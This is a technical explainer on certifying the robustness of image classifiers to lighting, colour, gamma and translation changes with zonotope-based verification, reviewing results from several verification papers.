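The brightening region lies inside the l-infinity ball of radius δ, but the original image is at one of the region's corners instead of its centre. Unlike in the ball, δ here mainly controls how many pixels can change. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.3 allows pixels with values between 0.7 and 0.8 to brighten, but it doesn't extend the range of a pixel of value 0.9, which could already reach white.

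### Counting the images

Gehr and colleagues calculated that the handwritten 8 has more than 10^1154 brightened versions. They set δ = 0.085 (a threshold of 0.915), which lets 84 pixels change, and assumed that the computer stores each pixel as a 64-bit number. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are only 2^−53 apart, so even an interval of length 1/255 contains about 3.5 × 10^13 of them.

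Image files usually store 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255. On this scale the threshold is 233.3, so a light pixel starts at level 234 or higher and has at most 22 possible values. The number of brightened images is therefore at most 22^84, or about 10^113. It is probably much lower, because many light pixels start close to white. Working backwards from 10^1154 gives a lower bound of about 10^34. Even 10^34 images are too many to test individually, but the zonotope needs at most 84 generators. Gehr and colleagues proved with one run of AI2 that a convolutional network labels all of these images an 8.

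If pixels can take only the 256 levels, the zonotope is no longer exact, because the region is a finite grid of points and the zonotope also contains everything between them. The worst-case margin of a linear classifier is still the same, because it occurs at a corner of the zonotope and every corner is a grid point.

### An exact enclosure of an unrealistic region

The idea for the region came from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which searches for test images on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. To find images that a camera could produce, it restricts the search to three kinds of change: different lighting, one rectangle that covers part of the view, and many tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on the lens. The lighting change raises or lowers all pixel values by the same amount. Starting from 2,000 images and using lighting changes alone, the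 search found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three MNIST networks.

Gehr and colleagues let each pixel above a threshold brighten independently and hold the darker pixels fixed. They describe their robustness property as stronger than the one in *DeepXplore* because of this independence, which is not quite right, since uniform lighting changes also alter the darker pixels. For example, adding 0.05 to every pixel of (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) gives (0.65, 0.9, 0.95), which is outside the region because the first pixel is below the threshold and has changed. If an image has even one pixel below the threshold, the region contains no uniformly brightened or darkened version of it, only the original. Every MNIST digit has hundreds of such pixels in its black background. A proof for the brightening region therefore does not show that a classifier withstands the lighting changes used in *DeepXplore*.

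The other argument for independent brightening is that light may fall on only part of an image, for example because of a shadow. The region captures this only partly. If a lamp lights the left half of a white digit, the region contains the image in which the light pixels on the left turn white and those on the right stay the same. But the lamp would also lighten the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, which the region doesn't allow. The region also contains images in which light pixels turn white in a checkerboard pattern, which no ordinary lamp would produce.

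So the region leaves out plausible images and includes implausible ones, although the zonotope encloses it exactly. Exactness means only that the zonotope matches the defined region geometrically. A verifier can't check whether the region is realistic, because that depends on what happens to images in the world. Treating each pixel separately makes the region easy to enclose but a poor model of light, which usually affects neighbouring pixels in similar ways.

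A zonotope can also enclose a more realistic set of perturbations exactly. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) models light that varies smoothly across an image by multiplying each pixel's value by one polynomial in the pixel's position and adding another. The new pixel values are linear in the polynomials' coefficients, so if each coefficient ranges over an interval, the perturbed images form a zonotope with one generator per coefficient. Cubic polynomials in two dimensions have 16 coefficients each, so the zonotope has 32 generators, regardless of the number of pixels.

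The realism of the images matters most when a proof fails. A successful proof covers every image in the brightening region, so including the checkerboards does no harm. If the proof fails, the classifier may be misclassifying only unrealistic images.

### Two analyses of the same box

Gehr and colleagues took ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and set δ to 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085, which gave 60 problems per test set. They compared two ways of passing the region through a network. Box analysis keeps one interval for each neuron, and zonotope analysis keeps a zonotope at every layer.

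On the convolutional MNIST network, box analysis proved none of the problems for δ = 0.025 or above. Zonotope analysis proved 80 per cent of them at both 0.025 and 0.045, and at least one at 0.085. The gap was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the two analyses proved the same problems at 0.065 and 0.085. For the largest fully connected networks, which had nine layers of 200 neurons, the table gives the number of proofs with and without the smallest value of δ.

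| Test set | Analysis | All 60 problems | The 50 problems with δ ≥ 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Box | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Zonotope | 43 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Box | 25 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zonotope | 35 | 25 |

The last column is calculated from the reported totals and assumes that pixel values are grey levels divided by 255. The level just below white is then 254/255, or 0.9961. With δ = 0.001, only pixels that are already white pass the threshold of 0.999, and they cannot become brighter. The region therefore contains only the original image, which any sound method can handle. Ten of the eleven problems that box analysis proved on MNIST have such single-image regions.

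With δ = 0.005, only pixels at level 254 can change, and they can rise by one level. Nobody could see such a change, yet box analysis proved only one of the ten MNIST problems at this setting, while zonotope analysis proved all ten.

Both analyses start from the same box, which contains no spurious inputs, so the whole difference arises inside the network. In the three-pixel example, suppose two neurons compute u = x₂ + x₃ and v = x₂ − x₃ + 0.2. Over the region, u ranges over [1.75, 2] and v over [0.05, 0.3]. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If a neuron in the next layer adds them, x₃ cancels out and the result is 2x₂ + 0.2, which ranges over [1.9, 2.2].

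Box analysis remembers only the two intervals. It adds them and gets [1.8, 2.3], which is two-thirds wider than the true range, because it allows x₃ to be high in u and low in v at the same time. Zonotope analysis stores

u = 1.875 + 0.075e₁ + 0.05e₂,
v = 0.175 + 0.075e₁ − 0.05e₂.

When the neuron adds u and v, the e₂ terms cancel, leaving 2.05 + 0.15e₁, which has exactly the right range. In a nine-layer network, box analysis can lose relations like the one between u and v at many points, and each layer starts with the excess width from the layer before.

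Allowing AI2 to keep up to 64 zonotopes at once increased the number of proofs on the large MNIST network only from 43 to 45. The extra zonotopes could not have improved the input region, which was already exact. The paper also states that the 64 zonotopes did better at each of the four largest values of δ, which is inconsistent with these totals because it would require at least 47 proofs.

### Failed proofs and real failures

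Some of the remaining problems cannot be proved because the network misclassifies a brightened image. Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex, a much slower solver that, given enough time, either proves a property or finds a counterexample. Within an hour per problem, it proved no properties on the large MNIST network but found counterexamples for some.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a better idea of how common such failures are. They collected 602 problems with the same kind of brightening region on seven networks, and built a verifier, Charon, that searches for counterexamples as well as proofs. If it finds neither, it splits the box in two along one pixel and repeats the search on each half. Charon solved 84.7 per cent more problems than their reimplementation of AI2 with a single zonotope, and 59.7 per cent more than the version with 64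 zonotopes.

On the fully connected networks, Charon found counterexamples for 123 of 585 problems, or 21 per cent. Each counterexample is an image that the network misclassifies or comes within a tiny margin of misclassifying. If the network misclassifies the image, no verifier, however precise, could prove robustness for that problem. Because the box is exact, every counterexample lies in the brightening region. With a looser enclosure, Anderson and colleagues would have had to check whether the perturbation could produce each one. The networks differ from those in the AI2 experiments, so the 21 per cent doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to blame every failed proof on loose analysis.

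### Brightening attacks that darken

Later work sometimes used the name "brightening attack" for a different region. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) uses grey levels from 0 to 255 and lets every pixel at or above a threshold d take any value between 0 and δ times its original level. With d = 250 and δ = 0.01, the lightest pixels of a digit (an average of 15 pixels) turn almost black, with levels between 0 and about 2.55. The set is again a box, so a zonotope captures it exactly, but it doesn't contain the original image and is an even less realistic model of lighting than the original attack.

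Tran and colleagues compared several analyses on this region. Their own method, which uses ImageStars (similar to constrained zonotopes), proved between 71 and 100 per cent of the problems, depending on the network and the settings. Their reimplementation of zonotope analysis proved none, which they attribute to the many new variables it introduces. Both methods can represent the input region exactly, so the difference comes entirely from how they approximate the layers.

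Zonotopes can still work on some problems of this kind. Tran and colleagues also tested AI2's original region on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 48 of 100 images correctly. At δ = 0.015, the zonotope verifier DeepZ certified 44 of the 48 and the ImageStar method certified 46. The test was mild because no pixel could rise by more than three grey levels. DeepZ took 129 seconds and the ImageStar method took 468.

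In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2025) used another darkening version, in which every pixel at or above d can take any level from 0 to 255δ. They tested 1,000 MNIST images with hybrid zonotopes, in which some variables can only be −1 or 1. These sets can represent the bend in ReLU exactly, although the method can also simplify it to save time. With d = 245 and δ = 0.01, hybrid zonotopes and the linear-bound verifier α-CROWN both certified 86.2 per cent of the images on the smaller of two networks. With d = 200 and δ = 0.05, the rates were 69.2 per cent for hybrid zonotopes and 67.9 per cent for α-CROWN. On the larger network they were 68.8 and 66.7 per cent.

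If the darkening region were changed slightly, so that each light pixel could either keep its original value or drop to nearly black, an ordinary zonotope could no longer enclose it exactly. Each light pixel's possible values would have a gap in the middle, and a zonotope, being convex, would have to include every shade of grey in between. A hybrid zonotope could represent this region exactly by using a two-valued variable for each pixel to choose between the alternatives. AI2's definition also gives a pixel two alternatives, staying the same or rising towards white, but there is no gap between them because the original value is the lower end of the brightening interval.

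## Uniform brightness, contrast and other linear changes

The usual model of a uniform lighting change multiplies every pixel by a contrast factor a and adds the same brightness shift b to each. The image x becomes ax + b1, where 1 is an image whose pixels all equal 1. The lighting change in *DeepXplore* is the case a = 1.

Suppose a stays within r of a central value a₀, and b within s of b₀. Every perturbed image then has the form

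(a₀x + b₀1) + e₁(rx) + e₂(s1),

where e₁ and e₂ range independently over [−1, 1]. This is a zonotope with two generators, rx and s1, however many pixels the image has. It is a parallelogram in the plane that x and 1 span, or a line segment if all the pixels of x are equal. A single zonotope therefore captures the region exactly, and a linear score with weights w rises above its central value by at most r|w·x| + s|Σwᵢ|.

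The order of the two operations matters. Brightening the image before changing its contrast gives a(x + b1) = ax + ab1, which contains the product ab. If a ranges over [0.8, 1.2] and b over [−0.1, 0.1], this shift reaches ±0.08 at the lowest contrast and ±0.12 at the highest. The region is then a trapezoid, which is convex but has no centre of symmetry, so no zonotope equals it.

### What a box loses

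When only brightness changes, by a shift b in [−0.1, 0.1] applied to every pixel of a 784-pixel image, the possible images form a line segment. The smallest box around this segment is the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, in which each pixel can shift independently. A linear score with 392 weights of +1 and 392 of −1 does not change under a uniform shift, because the weights sum to 0. In the box, however, the pixels with positive weights can rise by 0.1 while the others fall by 0.1, which changes the score by 78.4.

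Image classifiers often have weights that nearly cancel, because filters that detect edges compare neighbouring pixels. Even for independent, normally distributed weights, the box allows an average change √784 = 28 times the true average.

A verifier can lose this relation between pixels even if it starts from the exact region. Henriksen and Lomuscio put a layer that computes x + b1 in front of a network, so that b is the only input. They proved that interval analysis then gives the same output bounds as for the full l-infinity ball, because it keeps only a range for each pixel after the first layer.

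They also measured the effect on training by training CIFAR-10 networks to resist the smooth lighting changes described in the previous section. They bounded the inner layers either with intervals or with linear functions of the lighting parameters, then certified both kinds of network with the linear bounds. For the smallest changes, the certified rates were close, at 77.8 per cent for interval training and 81.3 per cent for linear-bound training. For changes 40 times as large, the rates were 35.2 and 62.9 per cent. Interval training also reduced ordinary accuracy much more, to 46.3 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for linear-bound training.

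DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, in *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, compared uniform shifts with l-infinity balls on small X-ray and skin images. On one X-ray network, the verifier found a counterexample in 23 runs under uniform shifts and in only one under l-infinity noise. They conclude that uniform shifts expose more severe failures. However, their shifts went up to 5 or 10 grey levels, while their balls had radii of only 1 to 5. At equal radius, uniform shifts could not expose failures that the ball misses, because the ball contains every uniformly shifted image.

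### Clipping bends the path

The enclosure is no longer exact once the result is clipped to the valid range, [0, 1]. Suppose we brighten a two-pixel image, (0.95, 0.5), by up to 0.1. Both pixels rise together until the first reaches 1, at (1, 0.55). Then only the second rises, until the image is (1, 0.6). Any convex enclosure of this path must contain the midpoint of its endpoints, (0.975, 0.55), which no amount of brightening produces.

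A zonotope can enclose the bent path with the slanted band that verifiers use for ReLU. The band bounds the first pixel between 0.95 + 0.5b and 0.975 + 0.5b, which requires one extra generator of length 0.0125. The resulting parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle formed by the path's ends and its bend. One corner of the parallelogram is at (1.025, 0.6), where the first pixel is brighter than white.

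The error is small for one pixel but adds up over many. On an MNIST digit with b in [−0.1, 0.1], every black background pixel stays at 0 while b is negative and rises once b is positive, so the zonotope needs an extra generator of length 0.025 for each one. If 600 pixels are black and their weights are half +1 and half −1, the true change in their total score is 0, but the zonotope allows anything from −15 to 15 and the box anything from −30 to 30. Pixels with the same original value always move together, so a verifier could give them one shared generator, which would reduce the zonotope's range to 0.

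Splitting the path at its bends makes the enclosure exact, because each piece is then a straight segment, which is a zonotope with one generator. For an image with 256 grey levels, the path can bend only at values of b where one of those levels reaches black or white. There are at most 51 such values in [−0.1, 0.1], so at most 52 zonotopes are needed, whatever the size of the image.

If contrast also varies, between 0.9 and 1.1, the bends become lines that cut the rectangle of parameter values into at most 377 polygons. Many of these have no centre of symmetry, but each can be divided into triangles. A triangle is exactly the union of three overlapping parallelograms, one at each corner, reaching halfway along the two sides that meet there. So about 2,300 zonotopes are always enough.

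Treating the clip as part of the network is simpler in practice. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) write the clip as ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1), where y is the unclipped pixel. The verifier's input is then the interval or rectangle of parameter values, which a box represents exactly. This suits existing tools, most of which expect a norm ball or a box. In *SoK*, a survey of certification, Li, Xie and Li (2020) focus on norm balls for the same reason and treat methods for other perturbations as extensions.

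The added layer does not remove the error, because its ReLU bands produce the same parallelogram as before. The advantage is that the verifier can still split the parameters when a proof fails. Halving the range of b narrows every pixel's range, whereas halving one pixel's range in an l-infinity ball leaves the other 783 unchanged.

### Attack lines and bias fields

The same reasoning applies to any change that is linear in a few parameters. The simplest such change moves the original image x in a fixed direction. Gehr and colleagues used changes of this kind to compare defences against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes a direction ρ in which the network is likely to fail and takes one step along it. Their region, which contains every point x + tρ with t between 0 and δ, is a zonotope with centre x + (δ/2)ρ and a single generator, (δ/2)ρ.

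Gehr and colleagues tested four versions of an MNIST convolutional network on 20 images, using binary search to find the largest δ that AI2 could certify. The average was 0.026 for the undefended network. Two defences that train against one-step attacks raised it only to 0.031 and 0.042, but training against a multi-step attack raised it to 0.209, and this network had the largest bound on every image. The regions contain no points off the line, so the differences come from the networks and from how tightly AI2 can analyse them. Each bound covers only one direction, computed separately for each network, so 0.209 is not a certified l-infinity radius. The lines are also not clipped to the valid pixel range, so they include images with negative pixel values where ρ darkens a black pixel.

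Perturbations along a line also appear in industrial use. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) examined a network that detects wildfires in infrared images from aircraft. They multiplied a fire signal by a strength s between 1 and 2 and added it to a background. A stronger fire should never lower the detector's confidence below its value at s = 1. α,β-CROWN proved this property in 56 per cent of the 2,011 cases and found a counterexample in the rest, taking no more than five minutes per case.

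In their second test, Refaeli and colleagues also let the sensor's blur vary. The four parameters were the fire's position in two directions, its intensity and the width of the blur, and the pixels depended on them nonlinearly. They trained a small network to imitate the blur and put it in front of the detector. This time 1,251 of the 2,011 cases were still unresolved after four hours. The two tests also differ in the number of parameters, the shape of the region and the property to be proved, so comparing them does not show how much of the difficulty comes from nonlinearity alone.

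Bias fields, the smooth polynomial lighting changes from the previous section, have more parameters but are still linear. Uniform contrast and brightness changes are the case with constant polynomials. A benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) has 16 parameters, the coefficients of a multiplicative cubic field. At the benchmark's setting of 0.06, the constant coefficient ranges over [0.94, 1.06] and the other 15 over [−0.004, 0.004]. The field can change the brightness by about 6 per cent in one corner of the image and 12 per cent in the opposite corner. Before clipping, the set of perturbed images is a zonotope with 16 generators in 3,072 dimensions.

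Having few inputs also helps with large networks. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) encoded multiplicative fields as network operations and analysed models with up to 6.5 million ReLU neurons, trained on data including ImageNet photographs and MRI scans.

### Hue, saturation and lightness

Colour changes are only piecewise linear. When an image's saturation changes by the same amount everywhere, each pixel's red, green and blue values change linearly until that pixel becomes grey or fully saturated. Changing the lightness adds another bend to a pixel's path, halfway between black and white. A full turn of the hue through the colour wheel bends each pixel's path six times. Pixels reach these bends at different parameter values, so the path of a 32 × 32 image can have up to 6,144 bends over a full turn.

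Mohapatra and colleagues wrote all three changes as ReLU layers in their framework, Semantify-NN. For each of 200 test images, they searched for the largest change that a verifier could certify. The table gives the averages for a fully connected CIFAR-10 network. Hue runs from 0 to 6 around the colour wheel, and the other two run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the smallest change at which a grid search found a misclassification.

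| Change | Separate interval for each pixel | Shared parameter | Shared parameter with splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

With separate intervals, the verifier could certify a lightness change of only about a quarter of one grey level. Keeping the shared parameter raised this 47-fold, and splitting the parameter's range raised it another fivefold, to within 8 per cent of the smallest change that caused a failure. Splitting took little extra computation because a few pieces were enough.

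Hue leaves a wider gap, and convexity is also an obstacle for large hue changes. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a verifier based on linear bounds that certifies a set of images in one pass also certifies every blend of them. Turning the hue halfway round the wheel replaces each colour with its opposite, and averaging the original and the result gives the same image in grey. A single pass over the full wheel can therefore succeed only if the classifier also recognises the greyscale version, which no hue change produces from a colourful image. A traffic-sign classifier that recognises signs of any hue but not grey ones would be robust to hue changes but impossible to certify this way. Splitting the wheel into smaller ranges avoids the problem.

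### Gamma and real cameras

Gamma correction raises each pixel to a power γ, which leaves black and white unchanged and moves the greys by different amounts. As γ varies, the image follows a curve with no straight stretches, so splitting the range of γ can never make a union of zonotopes exact, but the curve bends only slightly. For γ between 0.9 and 1.1, the gap between parallel linear bounds is widest for pixels near 0.135, which move by about 0.054 in total. The gap there is about 0.0027, less than one grey level. Splitting the range into k pieces divides the gap by roughly k², so ten pieces reduce it to about 0.00003.

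*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) uses randomized smoothing to certify gamma correction without enclosing the images. Randomized smoothing applies many random corrections to an image and takes the most common label. Two gamma corrections in a row are equivalent to one whose power is the product of the two, so the paper draws γ from distributions suited to multiplication. The guarantee is statistical and holds for the smoothed classifier, whereas a zonotope proof holds with certainty for the original network.

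Some lighting changes have no known formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) learns them from data, for example by training a network to turn low-contrast photographs of house numbers into high-contrast ones. Training traffic-sign classifiers with a learned model of brightness improved their accuracy in tests by 10 to 20 per cent, but did not certify their robustness. To certify robustness to such a change, a verifier would have to analyse the learned model too, as with the wildfire detector's blur.

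Whether a uniform change describes a real change in lighting depends on the camera. If the camera stores light intensity raised to a fixed power, multiplying the light by k multiplies every stored pixel by a fixed power of k. This is a pure contrast change, which a zonotope captures exactly until pixels turn white. With other response curves, the image generally follows a curved path as the light changes, which a zonotope cannot capture exactly. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) tests robot controllers under a global shift with clipping in simulation and under real lamps, where sensor noise and a nonlinear camera response also affect the image.

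Cameras also adjust their exposure. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), an 11.5-fold drop in room light changed the average brightness of a robot's front camera image by 3 per cent, while its wrist camera's image became 19 per cent darker. Converting a certified range for b into a range of room lighting therefore requires a model of the particular camera.

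## Translations

A translation shifts the whole image, for example two pixels to the right and one down. Whatever leaves the frame is lost, and black pixels usually fill the gap on the opposite side. Like a uniform lighting change, a translation has only two parameters, but each pixel's new value comes from other pixels instead of its own old value.

### Whole-pixel shifts

If images are shifted only by whole numbers of pixels, no enclosure is necessary. Shifts of up to 2 pixels each way allow five horizontal distances and five vertical ones, which gives 25 images. Running the classifier on all 25 determines whether it is robust to these shifts, without including spurious inputs or approximating any layer.

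Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a verifier called VeriVis on this idea. It rounds every shift to whole pixels, so the number of possible shifts grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image. For shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, they count 400 images (441 with both ends of the range). VeriVis checked them in an average of 8.6 seconds per photograph on VGG-19, a classifier far larger than any that AI2 could analyse, without access to the network's weights. On average over ten photographs, whole-pixel shifts changed the label up to 19 times with ResNet-50 and 197 times with Xception.

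An image can also shift by a fraction of a pixel. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that enumeration then fails, because fractional shifts produce uncountably many images. Rounding to 256 grey levels would make the set finite but still large. As an MNIST digit moves one pixel to the right, each of the image's 784 pixels can change its grey level up to 255 times, so there can be up to about 200,000 different images.

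### Fractional shifts along one axis

To shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, a program has to estimate the brightness between pixel centres. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes bilinear interpolation as the most common rule for this. It gives a point between four pixel centres a weighted average of the four pixels' values. A pixel whose centre is u pixels horizontally and v pixels vertically from the point has weight (1 − u)(1 − v). For example, if the point is a quarter of a pixel to the right of a pixel's centre and half a pixel below it, that pixel and the one below it each have weight 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two pixels to their right each have weight 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

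The program finds each pixel of the shifted image by looking up the point of the original that has moved there. If the image moves right by a fraction t of a pixel, this point is t to the left of the pixel's centre, at the same height. The pixel's own old value therefore has weight 1 − t and its left neighbour's has weight t. These weights are the same for every pixel, because all pixels move by the same distance, so the whole shifted image is

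(1 − t)x + t Sx,

where Sx is the image x shifted right by one whole pixel. As t goes from 0 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from x to Sx. This line segment is a zonotope with centre (x + Sx)/2 and a single generator, (Sx − x)/2.

The next pixel of movement gives the segment from Sx to S²x, and so on. If a range of shifts begins at a whole pixel and is k pixels long, the region is exactly k segments, joined end to end at the whole-pixel images. Shifts of up to 2 pixels left or right need four zonotopes with one generator each, regardless of image size. If a range begins or ends between whole pixels, the outer segments are shorter and the region can include one more segment.

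A box encloses the shifts of the row (0, 1, 0) less precisely than a zonotope does. Moving the row right by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 1, gives (0, 1 − t, t). The zonotope with centre (0, 0.5, 0.5) and generator (0, −0.5, 0.5) encloses these rows, and every row in it has the same total brightness as the original, 1. In the smallest box, the second and third pixels range over [0, 1] independently, so the box also contains the blank row (0, 0, 0) and the row (0, 1, 1). If a digit 1 is a vertical stroke one pixel wide, the box for this shift contains an entirely black image. A verifier that starts from the box can succeed only if the classifier labels the black image a 1.

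Calculating step by step with intervals can produce an even larger box. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are both white, so the shifted value is (1 − t) + t = 1 for every t. If the verifier gives 1 − t and t separate ranges of [0, 1], their sum has a range of [0, 2]. Balunović and colleagues say this kind of accumulated loss is why interval methods certified none of their MNIST images for shifts of up to 2 pixels along both axes.

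### One zonotope for a longer shift

As the pixel row (1, 0, 0) shifts right by up to two pixels, it moves in a straight line to (0, 1, 0) and then in another to (0, 0, 1). Two line segments capture this path exactly. A single zonotope is convex, so it must contain the whole triangle between the three rows. That triangle includes (0.5, 0, 0.5), two half-bright pixels with a dark pixel between them, which no shift produces.

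The zonotope's symmetry adds further area, because any centrally symmetric convex set that lies in the plane of a triangle and contains it has at least twice the triangle's area. If the set's centre O is outside the triangle, the triangle and its mirror image through O do not overlap, and the set contains both. If O is inside, the lines from O to the corners A, B and C divide the triangle into OAB, OBC and OCA. The mirror images of the corners through O are A′, B′ and C′. The triangles OAB′ and OA′B each have the same area as OAB, because reversing one side at O does not change the area. OBC and OCA each have two such partners as well. The six partners fit around O without overlapping, and the set contains all of them, so its area is at least twice that of ABC.

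A parallelogram reaches this minimum. Its corners are the three rows and (1, −1, 1), which is impossible because its middle pixel is darker than black. Every symmetric enclosure in this plane contains a row with a negative pixel. The mirror images of the three rows would all be free of negative values only if each pixel of the centre were at least 0.5, but the centre's three pixels add up to only 1.

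The zonotope can also extend outside the plane. The cube in which each pixel ranges over [0, 1] meets the plane exactly in the triangle, but it also contains rows with the wrong total brightness, including an all-black row and an all-white one.

The triangle is an extreme case among plane shapes. *On Axial Symmetry in Convex Bodies* (Goenka, Moore and colleagues, 2023) cites a classical result that the largest centrally symmetric shape inside a triangle has two-thirds of the triangle's area, the lowest share for any convex shape in the plane. *Sharpening Geometric Inequalities using Computable Symmetry Measures* (2013) uses another measure, the Minkowski asymmetry, which is how much a shape must grow to contain a shifted mirror image of itself. It is 1 for symmetric shapes and 2 for a triangle. Since any zonotope around the triangle contains the triangle's mirror image, its scaling factor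 is at least 2.

A single zonotope encloses longer shifts less tightly. If one bright pixel moves k pixels along a row, the scaling factor is at least k. Let c be the common centre. Its k + 1 pixel values must add up to 1, since otherwise the enclosure leaves the flat subspace of the region and the factor is infinite. The enclosure contains the mirror image about c of the row in which only pixel i is bright, and pixel i has value 2cᵢ − 1 there. If the scaling factor is r, the enclosure lies inside the convex hull enlarged r times about c, where pixel i is at least −(r − 1)cᵢ. Hence 2cᵢ − 1 ≥ −(r − 1)cᵢ, which gives (r + 1)cᵢ ≥ 1. Adding this up over all k + 1 pixels gives r + 1 ≥ k + 1. For a shift of 10 pixels, one zonotope has a scaling factor of at least 10, whereas ten segments are exact.

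The position of the cuts matters as well as their number. If the image (0, 1, 0) moves by up to half a pixel in either direction, the range is one pixel long, but the path turns at (0, 1, 0) and its convex hull is again a triangle. A verifier should therefore cut the range at whole pixels.

### Shifts along both axes

Now let the image move right by s and down by t, both between 0 and 1. Write x₀₀ for the original image, x₁₀ for the image shifted one pixel right, x₀₁ for the image shifted one pixel down, and x₁₁ for the image shifted by one pixel in both directions. The bilinear weights are again the same at every pixel, so the shifted image is

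(1 − s)(1 − t)x₀₀ + s(1 − t)x₁₀ + (1 − s)t x₀₁ + st x₁₁.

Multiplying out gives

x₀₀ + s(x₁₀ − x₀₀) + t(x₀₁ − x₀₀) + st D, where D = x₀₀ − x₁₀ − x₀₁ + x₁₁.

Without the last term, the region would be a parallelogram. The product st bends it into a curved surface unless D is zero or lies in the plane of the parallelogram, and no finite set of zonotopes can represent a curved surface exactly.

D is large where the image has fine detail in both directions. It is zero along a straight vertical or horizontal edge and wherever brightness changes at a constant rate. An isolated white pixel on a black background gives D four nonzero entries (1, −1, −1 and 1). Entries can reach 2 in magnitude, for example where a thin diagonal stroke crosses the background.

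To enclose the surface, write s = (1 + a)/2 and t = (1 + b)/2, where a and b range over [−1, 1]. The shifted image becomes

c + a g₁ + b g₂ + ab D/4,

where c is the average of the four images, g₁ = (x₁₀ + x₁₁ − x₀₀ − x₀₁)/4 and g₂ = (x₀₁ + x₁₁ − x₀₀ − x₁₀)/4. The product ab also lies between −1 and 1. Replacing it with a new, independent variable gives a zonotope with three generators, g₁, g₂ and D/4, that contains the whole surface. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe this replacement as a general method and explain that it loses the dependence between terms. Here, the zonotope allows the new variable to be −1 even when a and b are both 1.

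Shifting the isolated white pixel by half a pixel in both directions spreads its light over four pixels, at 0.25 each. With a and b still at 0, the zonotope also contains images in which two diagonally opposite pixels have value 0.5 and the other two are black. At one corner of the zonotope, three pixels have value 0.5 and the fourth has −0.5.

Over the surface, a linear score is a constant plus βa + γb + δab, where δ = w·D/4. The score is linear in a for fixed b and linear in b for fixed a, so its largest value is at a corner, where a and b are ±1. A linear classifier that withstands every whole-pixel shift in the range therefore also withstands the fractional shifts in between. A deep network that withstands the whole-pixel shifts may still fail on fractional ones, because a half-pixel shift blurs the image.

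Within the zonotope, the score can rise by |β| + |γ| + |δ| above its central value. On the true surface, the signs of a and b determine the sign of the third term. If the third term is negative when the first two are positive, the attacker does best by making the smallest of the three negative, so the zonotope overestimates the maximum score by twice the size of that term. This overestimate is never more than |w·D|/2.

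Cutting each side of the unit square of shifts into k parts reduces this error. Within each of the resulting k² pieces, s and t each differ from their central values by at most 1/(2k). The product of these two variations is at most 1/(4k²), so the third generator becomes D/(4k²). A range of 2 pixels each way consists of 16 unit squares. The last column of the table gives the length of the third generator at each affected pixel for an isolated white pixel, in steps of 1/255.

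| Parts per side (k) | Zonotopes per unit square | Zonotopes for ±2 pixels | Third generator | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 | D/4 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | D/16 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 400 | D/100 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,600 | D/400 | 0.6 |

Halving the error requires twice as many zonotopes. The error is D/(4N) for any division of the square into N equal rectangles, including N strips made by cutting only one side, because the product term depends only on the area of a piece. Cohen and colleagues split shifts of up to one pixel each way into squares with sides of 0.2 pixels, which corresponds to k = 5.

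This improvement does not change the scaling factor. For the isolated white pixel, the convex hull of the surface is a tetrahedron with the four images as corners. The zonotope is a slanted box around it with three times the volume and a scaling factor of 3, the minimum for a symmetric enclosure of a tetrahedron. Each smaller piece has the same proportions after stretching, so its factor is also 3, although its spurious images are much closer to real ones.

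Balunović and colleagues instead bound each pixel between the two linear functions with the smallest average gap. At a pixel where D has the entry d, the smallest possible average gap over a whole unit square is |d|/2, which two parallel bounds achieve. As a zonotope, these bounds need a separate generator of length |d|/4 for every affected pixel, whereas D/4 is one generator that moves all of them together. For the isolated white pixel, the shared generator keeps the total brightness at 1 because the entries of D cancel, but separate generators let the total range from 0 to 2. Pixel-by-pixel bounds work for any transformation, but for translations they discard a relation between pixels that the four-image formula supplies.

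### Keeping the product exactly

A polynomial zonotope needs no replacement variable, because it can multiply a generator by a product of powers of shared variables. An example from Kochdumper and Althoff has two shared variables, α₁ and α₂, and an independent one, β₁:

(4, 4) + α₁(2, 0) + α₂(1, 2) + α₁³α₂(2, 2) + β₁(1, 0).

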